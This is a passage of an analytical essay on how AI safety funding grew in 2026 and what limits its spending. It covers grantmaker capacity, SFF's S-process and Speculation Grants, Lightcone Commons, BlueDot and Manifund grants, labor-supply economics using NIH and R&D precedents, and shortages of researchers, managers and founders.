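Funding for individuals has swung the most. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year through 2024, but its public database lists only 20 for 2025, and it announced its closure in August 2026. By then BlueDot Impact had begun making small grants. By November it had made 1,276, almost all in 2026, for a total of $9.15 million. The average is about $7,200, which is enough for equipment, travel or a short project but not for a year's salary. BlueDot also offers up to $200,000 to people moving into the field full time. So someone who wants to start working on AI safety has a better chance of getting funded now than a year ago.

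Independent researchers already in the field who need another year of support have fewer obvious sources of funding. One of Harms's grantees, Florian Dietz, had a good record and lived on grants of this kind. Harms gave him $20,000 and hoped a big funder would give him more. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026) describes many small projects that fall below the large funders' thresholds or outside their networks, and says outsiders can't tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will shut down next quarter without another $30,000. The two small rounds with published ratings suggest that a few million dollars would have funded the good applicants who received nothing. The field has many times that much money, but someone would have to read several hundred applications to find those applicants.

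## Why grantmaking capacity limits spending

Reading applications is only part of a grantmaker's work. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. He guesses that he spent a third of his time on work other than grants, such as advising grantees, making introductions, hiring, and writing strategy memos. He spent the rest moving grants through a series of steps, and too little staff time at any step can delay funding.

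### From finding a project to renewing the grant

Before a funder can support a project, someone has to find it. In passive grantmaking, applicants send in proposals and the grantmaker judges them. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker starts from a gap in the field and may recruit a founder, design a new call for proposals or persuade an existing grantee to take on a new line of work.

The grantmaker then investigates whether the plan makes sense and whether the team can carry it out. The investigation often changes the grant. Hazell might ask for a budget that expands one activity and cuts another, or make the second half of the money depend on reaching milestones. A funder without time for this has to turn away proposals it can't assess, which Astral Codex Ten gave as one reason good ideas went unfunded in its 2025 round.

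The investigator then has to write up the grant and argue for its approval, because a grant that looks obviously good to a specialist may not look that way to a chief executive with many other duties.

Paying the grant can also be slow. SFF can support an independent researcher only through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers the money for them. Grants to companies need contracts, and some countries are very hard to send money to. A commenter on Muehlhauser's May 2026 post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, pointed out that legal risk and operating costs rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size.

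When a grant runs low, the grantee asks for more money. Some renewals go through very quickly. Others take longer because the grantmaker helps shape the grantee's next projects. For example, one Coefficient Giving grantmaker worked with its grantee Heron AI Security on a shortlist of pressing problems in information security, and Heron now has new programs that address them.

### Staff time per dollar

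According to Muehlhauser, starting a new organisation takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing a grant or choosing among applications, because the funder has to work out what is missing, find a founder and help the project get going. His team has moved towards this work anyway, because many of the gaps it cares about have not attracted good applications. To free staff for it, Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals in a year when its AI budget nearly tripled. Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both.

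If each investigation takes about the same time, a grantmaker can also place more money by making larger grants. Coefficient Giving would need about 590 grants to commit $1 billion at the 2025 average of $1.7 million on its main AI list, and about 310 at the 2026 average of $3.2 million. At $7,200, the average for BlueDot's small grants, it would need about 139,000. A funder with plenty of money and few staff therefore has good reason to enlarge its grants to organisations it already knows, which is probably one reason those organisations reached saturation first.

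### The case for more grantmakers

Hazell estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If it is about right, the $1.5 billion expected for 2026 comes to $25 million to $50 million per grantmaker. At Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He also thinks that more grantmakers would bring more money into the field, since donors give more readily when someone can find and check good projects for them.

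Hazell's best public example of what a grantmaker can achieve is MATS, which began as a student side project. Open Philanthropy gave the project $250,000 in 2019, and the first MATS cohort had five fellows. Hazell says many of the other successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders cannot verify part of his case.

Muehlhauser thought a new hire would likely move $30 million in the first year and could plausibly move more than $100 million. He wrote that when a strong candidate turned down an offer, the result was usually one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. He was advertising jobs, and Hazell was encouraging people to apply, so both had reason to state the need strongly.

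Muehlhauser's $30 million is higher than the average calculated from staff numbers. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused teams, and estimates 75 when a share of the operations, communications and partnerships staff is included. At $1 billion a year, the average is $23 million per person for the AI teams alone, or $13 million for the larger group. The 43 presumably include managers who handle few grants themselves, which lowers the average. Muehlhauser may also have counted money from the other donors whom Coefficient Giving advises, which is not part of the $1 billion.

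But some of the money a grantmaker handles would have been spent anyway, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants. If colleagues would have granted half of that money, a hire who handles $30 million adds $15 million in spending, which would still make the job unusually valuable.

The number of staff doesn't fix the amount they can spend, either. In August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, or about $8 million per person on the AI teams, four times the monthly average for the year. A few huge grants could explain much of that, in which case the amount depends heavily on grant size.

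Manifund estimates that other funders' 2026 giving per full-time worker ranges from about $4 million at Manifund itself to about $83 million at the OpenAI Foundation, which had publicly named only three people on its AI resilience team by November. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has about one full-time worker and an estimated $40 million in giving per worker.

### Objections to hiring more

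One commenter on Muehlhauser's post tried to check the claim by estimating how many workers there are per grantmaker. The commenter extrapolated earlier estimates to about 1,400 full-time workers in AI safety, assumed 50 grantmakers, and got 28 workers for each grantmaker. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker handles about three organisations, which seems manageable. Many of the 1,400 also work for AI companies or governments and need no grants.

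A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio left out the most important group, people who could work on AI safety if someone funded them. Much of the job is drawing those people in. The commenter was unconvinced, because a one-to-one ratio would plainly mean too many grantmakers, and a funder could in theory support an almost unlimited number of people.

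The ratio suggests that looking after the existing field can't take up most of the available staff time, so the case for more grantmakers depends on whether active grantmaking works. Another commenter argued that if money is plentiful and strong applicants are few, extra grantmakers help only if they can create applicants, and otherwise they should do research or other direct work themselves. This commenter expected creating applicants to be hard and had seen no evidence to justify confidence in it. Muehlhauser reports strong success, much of it with founders from outside his team's network, but gives no figures. The public record doesn't settle the question, because the largest of the new organisations have only just started.

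Others asked why Coefficient Giving didn't simply investigate less thoroughly. A grantmaker who works 45 weeks a year and spends three weeks on each investigation would make 15 grants a year. Cutting each investigation to two weeks would raise that to about 22, which for a team of 43 is equivalent to adding 21 people. By September Coefficient Giving had done much of this, but it still described staff time as its main constraint. Faster investigations help little with active grantmaking, where most of the time goes into deciding what should exist and finding someone to build it.

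Lighter checks are also risky. Hazell found most applicants honest but met some who were not. One commenter thought Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, so a funder can make an expensive mistake even with a well-known recipient.

The angriest objections came from people who had applied for the jobs. Muehlhauser had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied. One rejected applicant posted the rejection email, which said that more than 1,500 people had applied. It also said that successful candidates had meaningful prior exposure to AI safety or a related field, proposed strong projects, and did well on a short assignment. Scott Alexander had already complained about pleas for staff that end in mass rejections, and he no longer urges friends to respond to them.

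Hazell said that many bright young people apply, but people with perhaps six years of experience who can manage others and build a team are much scarcer. Funders are also slow to trust a new grantmaker, because a busy manager can't easily check a judgment about whom to fund, whereas a research group can review a new researcher's work before publishing it. He thought Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly. Muehlhauser partly disagreed about seniority. Four people who joined his team around the end of their studies had all directed a lot of money within 18 months, but a team can take on only so many juniors before it needs another manager.

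Several readers replied that Muehlhauser should then hire managers, or accept slightly weaker candidates. On his own figures, this is a strong objection. If a good hire moves $30 million that would otherwise go unspent, someone half as productive still moves $15 million. Leaving the post empty makes sense only if a weak hire would make harmful grants or take up management time worth even more. That is possible, but Muehlhauser didn't show it. By mid-October, a few weeks after Coefficient Giving said it was hiring aggressively, its careers page listed no open roles. Whatever the reason, a lack of applicants can't have been limiting hiring at that point.

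Training could give funders more candidates to choose from. In *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, three residents of a writing program argue for a grantmaking fellowship. They say that people can learn policy research from published papers, but funders keep their reasoning in private documents, so outsiders have almost nothing to study. A reader suggested retraining experienced grantmakers from other fields, who would mainly need to learn about AI safety. Another proposal, under Muehlhauser's post, was to start people on very small grants or part-time evaluation and give bigger budgets to those who did well.

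### The S-process and Speculation Grants

Instead of employing full-time grantmakers, a donor can ask people with other jobs to evaluate applications. SFF has done this since 2019 using the S-process, short for "simulation process". In 2025, twelve part-time recommenders evaluated applications for Jaan Tallinn (SFF, 2025).

For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do at each grant size. Software then allocates the recommender's budget one dollar at a time, wherever the next dollar does the most good. Suppose a recommender has $300,000 for two projects, Alpha and Beta. The first dollar to Alpha is worth 1 and the first dollar to Beta is worth 0.5, and the value of a project's next dollar falls by 0.25 for every $100,000 that project receives. Alpha gets the first $200,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 0.5. The two projects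 then share the remaining $100,000 equally, so Alpha ends up with $250,000 and Beta with $50,000.

The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, so the ones the donor trusts more have more money to give away. The recommenders don't have to agree. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, was recommended for $1.61 million. Three recommenders on a track focused on freedom contributed $1.56 million of that, while the three on a track focused on fairness contributed nothing. A committee that needed a majority might well have rejected the application.

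The S-process is slow, and SFF allows six to eight months for a round. Applications for the 2026 main round closed on April 22, and the recommendations came out on September 30.

SFF therefore also makes Speculation Grants. About 40 people, called Speculators, each have a budget of around $400,000 to $500,000 and can approve grants alone, in as little as a week. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. SFF later subtracts the grant from the amount recommended in the later round, but if that amount is smaller, the applicant keeps the full grant.

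The later round also determines how much each Speculator can give next time. In SFF (2025)'s example, Alice starts with $200,000 and approves $50,000 for an institute. The recommenders then judge that this $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 would have if each dollar had done as much good as the round's best dollar. Tallinn sets the refill rate, which in this example is three dollars for each dollar of that value, so Alice gets back $99,000 and now has $249,000. At that rate, her budget grows whenever her grants do more than a third as much good per dollar as the best grant in the round. This rewards Speculators for funding early what the recommenders will like later. They can still fund something the recommenders will dislike, but their budgets will shrink.

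An applicant needs a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in SFF's main round. In 2025, Principles of Intelligence received a Speculation Grant of $20,000 and a final recommendation of just over $1 million, so the $20,000 can't have met much of its funding need. Many others on the list received only $10,000 to $30,000. Grants this small now serve mainly to get applicants considered in the main round, with the Speculators acting as SFF's first screen.

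### The 2026 SFF round

The 2026 round had about 200 proposals after this screening, up from about 120 in 2025. SFF asked recommenders for 30 hours of work, which is about nine minutes per proposal if spread over all of them.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by one of the recommenders, describes the result. For one task, recommenders had an hour to look at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and score it for interest, which left about 20 seconds per application. The applications were so long that the author thinks he read none in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries, and the software sometimes deleted their work. Some also drew curves that didn't express their views. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million, until the author objected.

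The organisers disputed some of this. They found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. They pointed out that recommenders could divide up the proposals and had to form opinions on only 50. They defended the long application form, saying a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications.

Mowshowitz (2026), a more sympathetic recommender, raises similar concerns in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*. After his fourth SFF round, he writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" under the number of applications, though his overall view of it remained positive. He has consistently spent more than the allotted 30 hours, sometimes several times as much. He also says he would happily have seen his choices receive vastly more money than the round had, so he had found enough projects to fund but lacked the time to compare them.

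The more serious trouble came after the recommenders had finished. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the rounds for SFF, asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the panel's opinions were never binding, but that SFC had at first told recommenders and Speculators that the panel could approve or veto grants. In September SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged confusion, a backlash from evaluators and delays to decisions, and said that SFC had not gone ahead with some applications the evaluators wanted to fund. More evaluators wouldn't have prevented this, because the problem was unclear rules about who made the final decision.

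### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the website LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026. It uses a version of the S-process meant to fix the original's main faults. Applicants answer four questions instead of filling in SFF's long form, and evaluators can ignore applications outside their interests.

Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that donors who like the same project split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and wants the project to have up to $100,000, while another is giving $5 million and wants it to have up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone, so the first pays about $67,000 and the second about $83,000. This deals with a common problem in philanthropy, where each donor wants others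 to fund shared projects first so that they have more money left for projects only they care about.

Habryka tells donors to expect about 10 hours of work if they decide which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they choose projects themselves. Evaluators receive 2 percent of the money that follows their advice. If the first round distributes the expected $45 million, its 15 evaluators will share about $900,000, or $60,000 each on average. That is much better pay than most part-time nonprofit work, but being paid a percentage gives evaluators a reason to favour giving more. No donor or evaluator can veto a grant that someone else wants to make, so one donor can fund a project that no other donor understands or that everyone else thinks is harmful.

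The first round took about two months from deadline to decision, compared with five for SFF. Lightcone Commons now hopes to run a round every month. For projects that can't wait, donors can appoint "direct grantors", who work much like Speculators. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget.

### Regranting and rapid grants

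Manifund's regrantors can decide quickly because they often already know the field well. Its 2025 regrantors included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, each with at least $100,000 to give. Manifund (2025) describes typical grants of $5,000 to $50,000 for early-stage projects, though some are larger. Joel Becker of METR gave $150,000 to keep Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, going, and wrote on Manifund that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Asking colleagues is an easy way to get informed opinions, but it favours applicants they know.

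BlueDot Impact makes many more grants. Its rapid grants go up to $20,000. The application takes about 15 minutes, and the average decision takes five days. Manifund found two BlueDot staff members with the title "Talent Investor" and nobody with "grants" in their title. Two people doing nothing else from January to October would have had less than three hours for each of the 1,276 grants BlueDot had made by November. In September, Coefficient Giving gave BlueDot its program for people changing careers and money to run it, which spared Coefficient Giving's grantmakers many small decisions.

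The Long-Term Future Fund used to do much of this work. From January 2022 to April 2023 it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000. According to its payout report, it funded 37 percent of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. Its departing managers said it closed in August 2026 partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy.

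The fund set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The successor has one full-time employee and takes six to eight weeks to respond, or longer at present. It had published no grants by November.

### Project Tailwind

None of these programs is designed to create the large organisations that Muehlhauser's team thinks are missing. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is meant to create them, with staff doing less searching for founders. Coefficient Giving publishes a list of organisations it wants to see and invites founders to come forward, instead of approaching possible founders one by one.

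Founders can apply for $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea, $2 million to $20 million to set up an organisation, or $20 million to more than $200 million to expand one. The program automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or look AI-generated, and it may close if too many arrive. Someone still has to investigate every serious founder, so the program mainly saves time on finding founders, and it can't help much if suitable ones are scarce.

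### Speed, scrutiny and quality

| Source of money | Usual grant | Time to a decision | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | BlueDot staff |
| Manifund regrants | $5,000–$50,000 | Days | One regrantor, who gives reasons in public |
| SFF Speculation Grants | $10,000 to about $500,000 | As little as a week | One Speculator, whose choice recommenders grade later |
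| Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–$150,000 | 6–8 weeks or more | One full-time manager, with advisers |
| Lightcone Commons | Varies; $275,000 for Manifold Markets | About 2 months after the deadline | Each donor, usually on an evaluator's advice |
| SFF main round | $549,000 on average in 2026 | About 5 months after the deadline | Donors, on the advice of 12 recommenders |
| Coefficient Giving | $3.2 million on average on its main AI list | 12 days in the quickest published case; up to 3 months for open calls | The investigator and one colleague |

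Funders decide quickly on small grants, which makes sense because a mistake costs little. A hundred wasted grants of $7,200 would cost BlueDot $720,000, less than a quarter of the average grant on Coefficient Giving's list. But large grants don't always take longer. Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's $10 million grant faster than SFF decides on most $500,000 grants.

Slow decisions aren't always careful. SFF's main round takes five months, but applications spend most of that time waiting for part-time recommenders to find a few minutes for them. *SFF is very suboptimal* offers a guess that the round's choices achieve somewhat more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

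There is little evidence about the quality of fast grants. BlueDot has given out most of its money within the past year, so it is too early to know the results. Speculation Grants provide the best available check, because the recommenders later review the same applicants. In 2025, SFF had paid out about $6.7 million in Speculation Grants to organisations on its final list. Only $0.59 million of that, or 9 percent, exceeded what the recommenders thought the organisations should get.

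The true share of Speculators' money that the recommenders did not endorse is probably higher. Seven organisations on the list had received more from Speculators than the recommenders later proposed, and their excess accounts for the entire $0.59 million. The figure therefore seems to leave out organisations that got a Speculation Grant but no later recommendation. With about 120 proposals and 88 recommended grants, there may have been around 30 of these. If each had received $40,000, roughly the median on the list, the share would rise to about 23 percent. The recommenders would still have endorsed more than three quarters of the money that Speculators had given out months earlier. However, the recommenders are judging promise, much as the Speculators did, and nobody has yet published a comparison of what fast and slow grants achieved.

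## What happens when money grows faster than the supply of people

An organisation that receives a large grant has to hire people to do the work. If trained people are scarce, it may have to offer higher pay, and other employers may raise pay to keep their staff. Some of the new money then goes to people already in the field who would have done much the same work anyway.

### How a larger budget divides between pay and people

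Suppose a field spends its whole budget B on employing N people at average pay w, so B = wN. Higher pay attracts more people, so N = A × w^e, where A is a constant and e is the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage by which the number of workers rises when pay rises by 1 percent. Substituting for N gives B = A × w^(1+e). Pay is therefore proportional to B^(1/(1+e)), and the number of workers is proportional to B^(e/(1+e)).

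If e is 0.5, doubling the budget increases the number of people by 26 percent and their pay by 59 percent. The table gives results for other values of e and for a budget that grows by a factor of 2.65, as philanthropic funding for AI safety did from 2025 to 2026 by the cautious estimate.

| Elasticity e | Budget × 2: extra people | Budget × 2: rise in pay | Budget × 2.65: extra people | Budget × 2.65: rise in pay |
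|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 165% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 59% | 38% | 92% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 59% | 26% | 92% | 38% |
| 3 | 68% | 19% | 108% | 28% |

Adding one worker costs the field more than one salary, because the pay rise that attracts the newcomer also goes to everyone else. The full cost is w × (1 + 1/e), where w is the salary and e is the elasticity of labor supply. At $300,000 a year and an elasticity of 0.5, one more researcher costs $900,000, of which $600,000 is raises for existing staff. At an elasticity of 2, the cost is $450,000.

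A single employer may not notice the shortage of people, because it can fill its posts by hiring from other nonprofits at slightly better pay. Its own growth will look like evidence that money still buys research. But the field gains nobody unless someone from outside the field replaces the people who moved.

An elasticity of 0.5 is a pessimistic assumption over any long period. Freeman's *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor* reviewed a range of estimates and put the elasticity of supply to particular professions at about 2 to 3. Supply usually responds less within a single year, since people need time to train or change jobs. So 0.5 may be reasonable for senior researchers in 2026 and much too low for people who could enter the field by 2030.

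### Research subsidies and the pay of scientists

Most spending on research and development goes on salaries, so higher pay can absorb much of an increase in funding. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared US government research spending with the pay of scientific workers in the Current Population Survey, a large survey of households. Government spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work had close ties to defence.

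Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994. Mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. This is evidence against a general boom in engineering, which would probably have raised pay for civil engineers too.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research subsidies work may be 30 to 50 percent too high because they ignore the rise in pay. In the model above, an error of that size corresponds to an elasticity between 2 and 3.3, which is close to Freeman's range, and means that higher pay absorbed about a quarter to a third of the extra money. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into higher salaries, which is a much stronger claim than these figures support.

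Employers without subsidies also had to pay more for scientists, so they could afford less research. In AI safety, a small nonprofit without a large grant is in a similar position when better-funded groups raise their salaries.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied what happened to people working in the field. The increase was 76 percent after consumer price inflation, or 66 percent after inflation in the cost of biomedical research. The difference implies that research became only about 6 percent more expensive relative to other things, so most of the extra money seems to have paid for more research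 staff, equipment and supplies.

Many of the additional staff were junior. The number of postdocs, who have a doctorate and usually work in a senior scientist's lab, rose quickly, while the number of principal investigators, who run the labs, barely changed. Much of the increase came from foreign-born PhDs, about half of them trained outside the United States, which probably helped hold down pay. In the 1970s about three quarters of postdocs found academic jobs. By the 2000s no more than 20 to 30 percent could expect to work in academic research.

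Budget growth then slowed to 3 percent in 2004 and 2.2 percent in 2005, and after that the budget stayed flat. By 2007 it bought 10.9 percent less biomedical research than in 2004. The table adds up the paper's figures for R01 and equivalent grants, which pay for an individual scientist and a team.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
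| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

In 2006 NIH made fewer of these awards than it had before the doubling. It had raised the average value of a grant during the boom and then kept it from falling, so it had to cut the number of grants. Scientists responded by applying more often. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account by the same two economists in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that successful applicants were submitting about two proposals per award by 2007.

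It isn't clear how much science the doubling produced. The number of biomedical publications from US labs kept growing, but not much faster than before. Freeman and Van Reenen also cite work by Jacob and Lefgren, who compared scientists who narrowly won NIH grants between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed them. The grants had only a small effect on how much scientists published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Neither result shows what would have happened without the doubling, and publication counts don't capture any improvement in quality.

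The economists explain the trouble after 2003 with a model that others had used for factory investment. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, loses 5 percent each year, and is meant to grow to 2,000 in two years. It needs 550 newcomers in the first year and 575 in the second. After that it needs only 100 a year to stay the same size, so it can reach its target exactly and still have no jobs for most of the next group of trainees.

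Fast growth is also expensive, because opening five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If the cost rises with the square of the number of people added in a year, hiring 500 people in one year costs five times as much as hiring 100 a year for five years. Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend steady growth.

Their advice may not suit AI safety. They wanted a permanently larger research system, but someone who expects transformative AI within a few years may reasonably pay a lot more to get research done in 2027 instead of 2032. AI safety can also recruit people who already have most of the skills it needs. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted about 1.6 million US job postings for AI development between 2010 and early 2026. This counts advertisements rather than people, but it suggests a workforce far larger than the safety field. Biomedical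 research has no comparable reserve of people who could start after a few months of training.

AI safety is more exposed in other ways. Its philanthropic funding grew more in one year than the NIH budget did in five. It also depends on a few donors whose wealth may fall at the same time. Multi-year grants would delay a squeeze, but trainees who arrived after those grants were awarded could still find few openings.

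### How many people work in the field

Nobody has a reliable count of the people working in AI safety, so it is hard to say how fast the field is absorbing money. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 and 100. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published work for each organisation, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

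One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, but the data listed 30. Another, commenting on a second copy of the post, said the list omitted dozens of organisations that do at least some AI safety work. A third pointed out that estimates for past years keep rising as the author discovers more people, and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100 percent too low. However, part of that rise comes from the 2025 model's assumption that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the early years.

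The largest disagreement is over AI companies. The 2025 analysis gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a total of 85 technical safety staff, plus 20 people in governance. In March 2026 Olson estimated that those three companies and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4 percent of their more than 11,000 employees, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Olson's figure for OpenAI alone was around 200, eight times the 25 in the 2025 analysis. Six months of hiring can't explain most of that gap. Olson's definition of a safety role is unknown, and it may include policy staff or people who deal with product misuse.

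If the 2025 analysis had counted 373 company staff instead of 105, its total would be almost 1,400. Given growth since then and the organisations the analysis missed, a total of 2,000 people in late 2026 would not be surprising.

Technical staff had been growing by about 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent, according to the analysis. If those rates had continued while funding rose by a factor of 2.65, the money available per person would have doubled in a year. The real increase is probably smaller, because many grants cover several years and groups such as FAR.AI and Epoch AI plan to double or triple in size.

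### Which workers are scarce

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, finds shortages of several kinds of worker, though the evidence is much better for some shortages than for others.

| Kind of worker | What is known about supply | Main obstacle | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | 2,000–2,500 fellowship graduates expected in 2026 | Too few people to supervise them | Good on numbers, poor on later careers |
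| Senior researchers and research managers | Employers struggle to find them | Experience takes years to build | Interviews and other reports agree |
| Security specialists | Very few training programs | AI companies want the same people | Mostly job advertisements |
| Policy specialists | 15–20 fellowships, perhaps several hundred graduates a year | Government experience, location and sometimes citizenship | Thin; the fullest public survey dates from 2023 |
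| Operations staff and other generalists | Often hundreds of applicants per post | Employers want experience and knowledge of the field | Mostly anecdotes |
| Founders | Perhaps a few dozen new organisations a year | High risk with little extra reward | Very weak |

A research manager helps several researchers plan their projects, follows their progress and notices when one of them is stuck. Someone can do this well without being an outstanding researcher, so AI safety organizations could fill some of these jobs with people they now judge only on their research. But few applicants seem to aim for the job.

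Security is different because the AI companies need it so badly. Nearly half of their posts on the 80,000 Hours job board, which lists jobs on pressing global problems, called for information security skills. A nonprofit or government agency that wants a security specialist is bidding directly against these companies. According to the review, new training programs would help, but it is uncertain how long they would do so, given how capable AI models have become at security work.

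Policy employers reportedly want experienced political operators and people who combine technical knowledge with an understanding of government. Both are hard to produce through training. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that many technically strong candidates don't know how government institutions work and need direct experience to learn. Only a few of those interviews covered governance, though.

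Many generalists apply for jobs, but employers will accept few of them. An organisation can hire an accountant from any industry, but it usually wants a program manager who already knows AI safety. According to the review, there are almost no outside pools of people with experience building a field. One reader objected that environmental, labour and religious movements have done this work for decades and employ tens of thousands of people to do it. The objection has merit, because an organisation that recruits only from its own community will find few candidates even if many people elsewhere could learn the job.

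Many funders talk about a shortage of founders, but the review found no solid data showing one. No incubator (a program that helps founders start organisations) seems to have published figures on whether it lacks good applicants. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them. The way the field awards status could also contribute. Leading an organisation is riskier than doing research, often without more pay or prestige, and many programs for founders look for credibility that people usually earn through research. A shortage of leaders can also go unnoticed because a researcher may fill a vacant post out of duty.

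### Why thousands of applicants and unfilled posts coexist

Suppose an organisation has five senior researchers, who can each supervise three juniors. It can employ at most 15 juniors, however large its budget. If 1,000 people apply, it will reject 985 and still badly need a sixth senior researcher, who would do valuable research and make room for three more juniors. Offering juniors more money would attract more applications but wouldn't create more places.

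The people MATS interviewed described much the same situation. Organisations that can't spare time for supervision look for researchers who can work independently from the start, and few recent graduates can. NIH-funded research also had many junior researchers and few lab heads, but labs hired the juniors as labour and left them to compete for senior posts later. AI safety organisations seem to turn more junior researchers away at the beginning.

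Employers also struggle to recognise good candidates. MATS heard that the best evidence was having worked with someone or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. That favours people who already have contacts, while an able outsider may have no way to show that hiring them would be low-risk. Some rejected applicants could therefore probably do the job, and their irritation at talk of a talent shortage is partly justified, although there is also a real shortage of supervisors.

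Some of the remedies conflict. Several organisations told MATS that a three-month fellowship was too short to show whether someone could work without close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them screen four or five times as many people. A standard written assessment from each fellow's mentor would be cheaper and could help with both problems. These remedies all need little money, but they take time from senior people who are already short of it.

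Scarce talent isn't the only reason positions go unfilled. MATS found that some larger organisations had room for more people but couldn't get the headcount approved internally.

### Where the graduates of training programs go

Money increases the future supply of researchers mainly through training programs. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made around 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5.5 percent. It pairs its fellows with about 100 mentors, so to grow much it would need more mentors as well as a larger budget for stipends. Mentors come from the same group of senior researchers that employers are trying to hire.

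According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and many also leave places unfilled. In programs with unfilled places, money for more places can't be the immediate limit.

MATS reports that 80 percent of those who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10 percent founded an organisation. A review of several programs also suggested about 80 percent, but it warns against relying on that figure. The figure is also doubtful because existing organisations are not creating jobs fast enough to absorb so many people. If 80 percent of this year's 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows stayed, they would add 1,600 to 2,000 people to a field that may have only about 2,000. Some people take several fellowships and would be counted more than once, some return to university before taking a job, and others probably never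 find a post.

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, probably weighted towards people who had done well. When asked what MATS had done for them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. So a good part of the benefit seems to be helping employers identify skilled people. This is valuable when candidates are so hard to judge, but it doesn't increase the supply of skill by the same amount.

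The survey is less useful for measuring how many graduates join AI companies. According to its analysis, 50 to 100 percent of respondents in each cohort work at a leading AI company, but 83 to 100 percent work at an AI safety organisation. Those categories must overlap heavily, or one of the figures must be wrong. In an older analysis, from 2024, MATS found three alumni of the full program working on AI capabilities, meaning making models more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic, at least partly on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. This suggests that few graduates had moved into capabilities work by then, though people who left the field may have been less likely to answer.

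Training programs also need staff. MATS wants to double its team, and its *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for someone to fill more than 40 posts a year. Those hires should eventually increase the supply of researchers, but for now MATS is competing for program and research managers with the organisations it is meant to help.

### Competition from AI companies

AI companies can often outbid nonprofits because they can pay safety staff millions of dollars a year. If a nonprofit pays 20 researchers $250,000 each and a company offers one of them $1 million, matching the offer costs an extra $750,000 a year. If the nonprofit has to pay everyone equally, its payroll rises from $5 million to $20 million without adding any researchers. A donor could cover the increase, but an extra $15 million a year is a lot to spend to keep one person.

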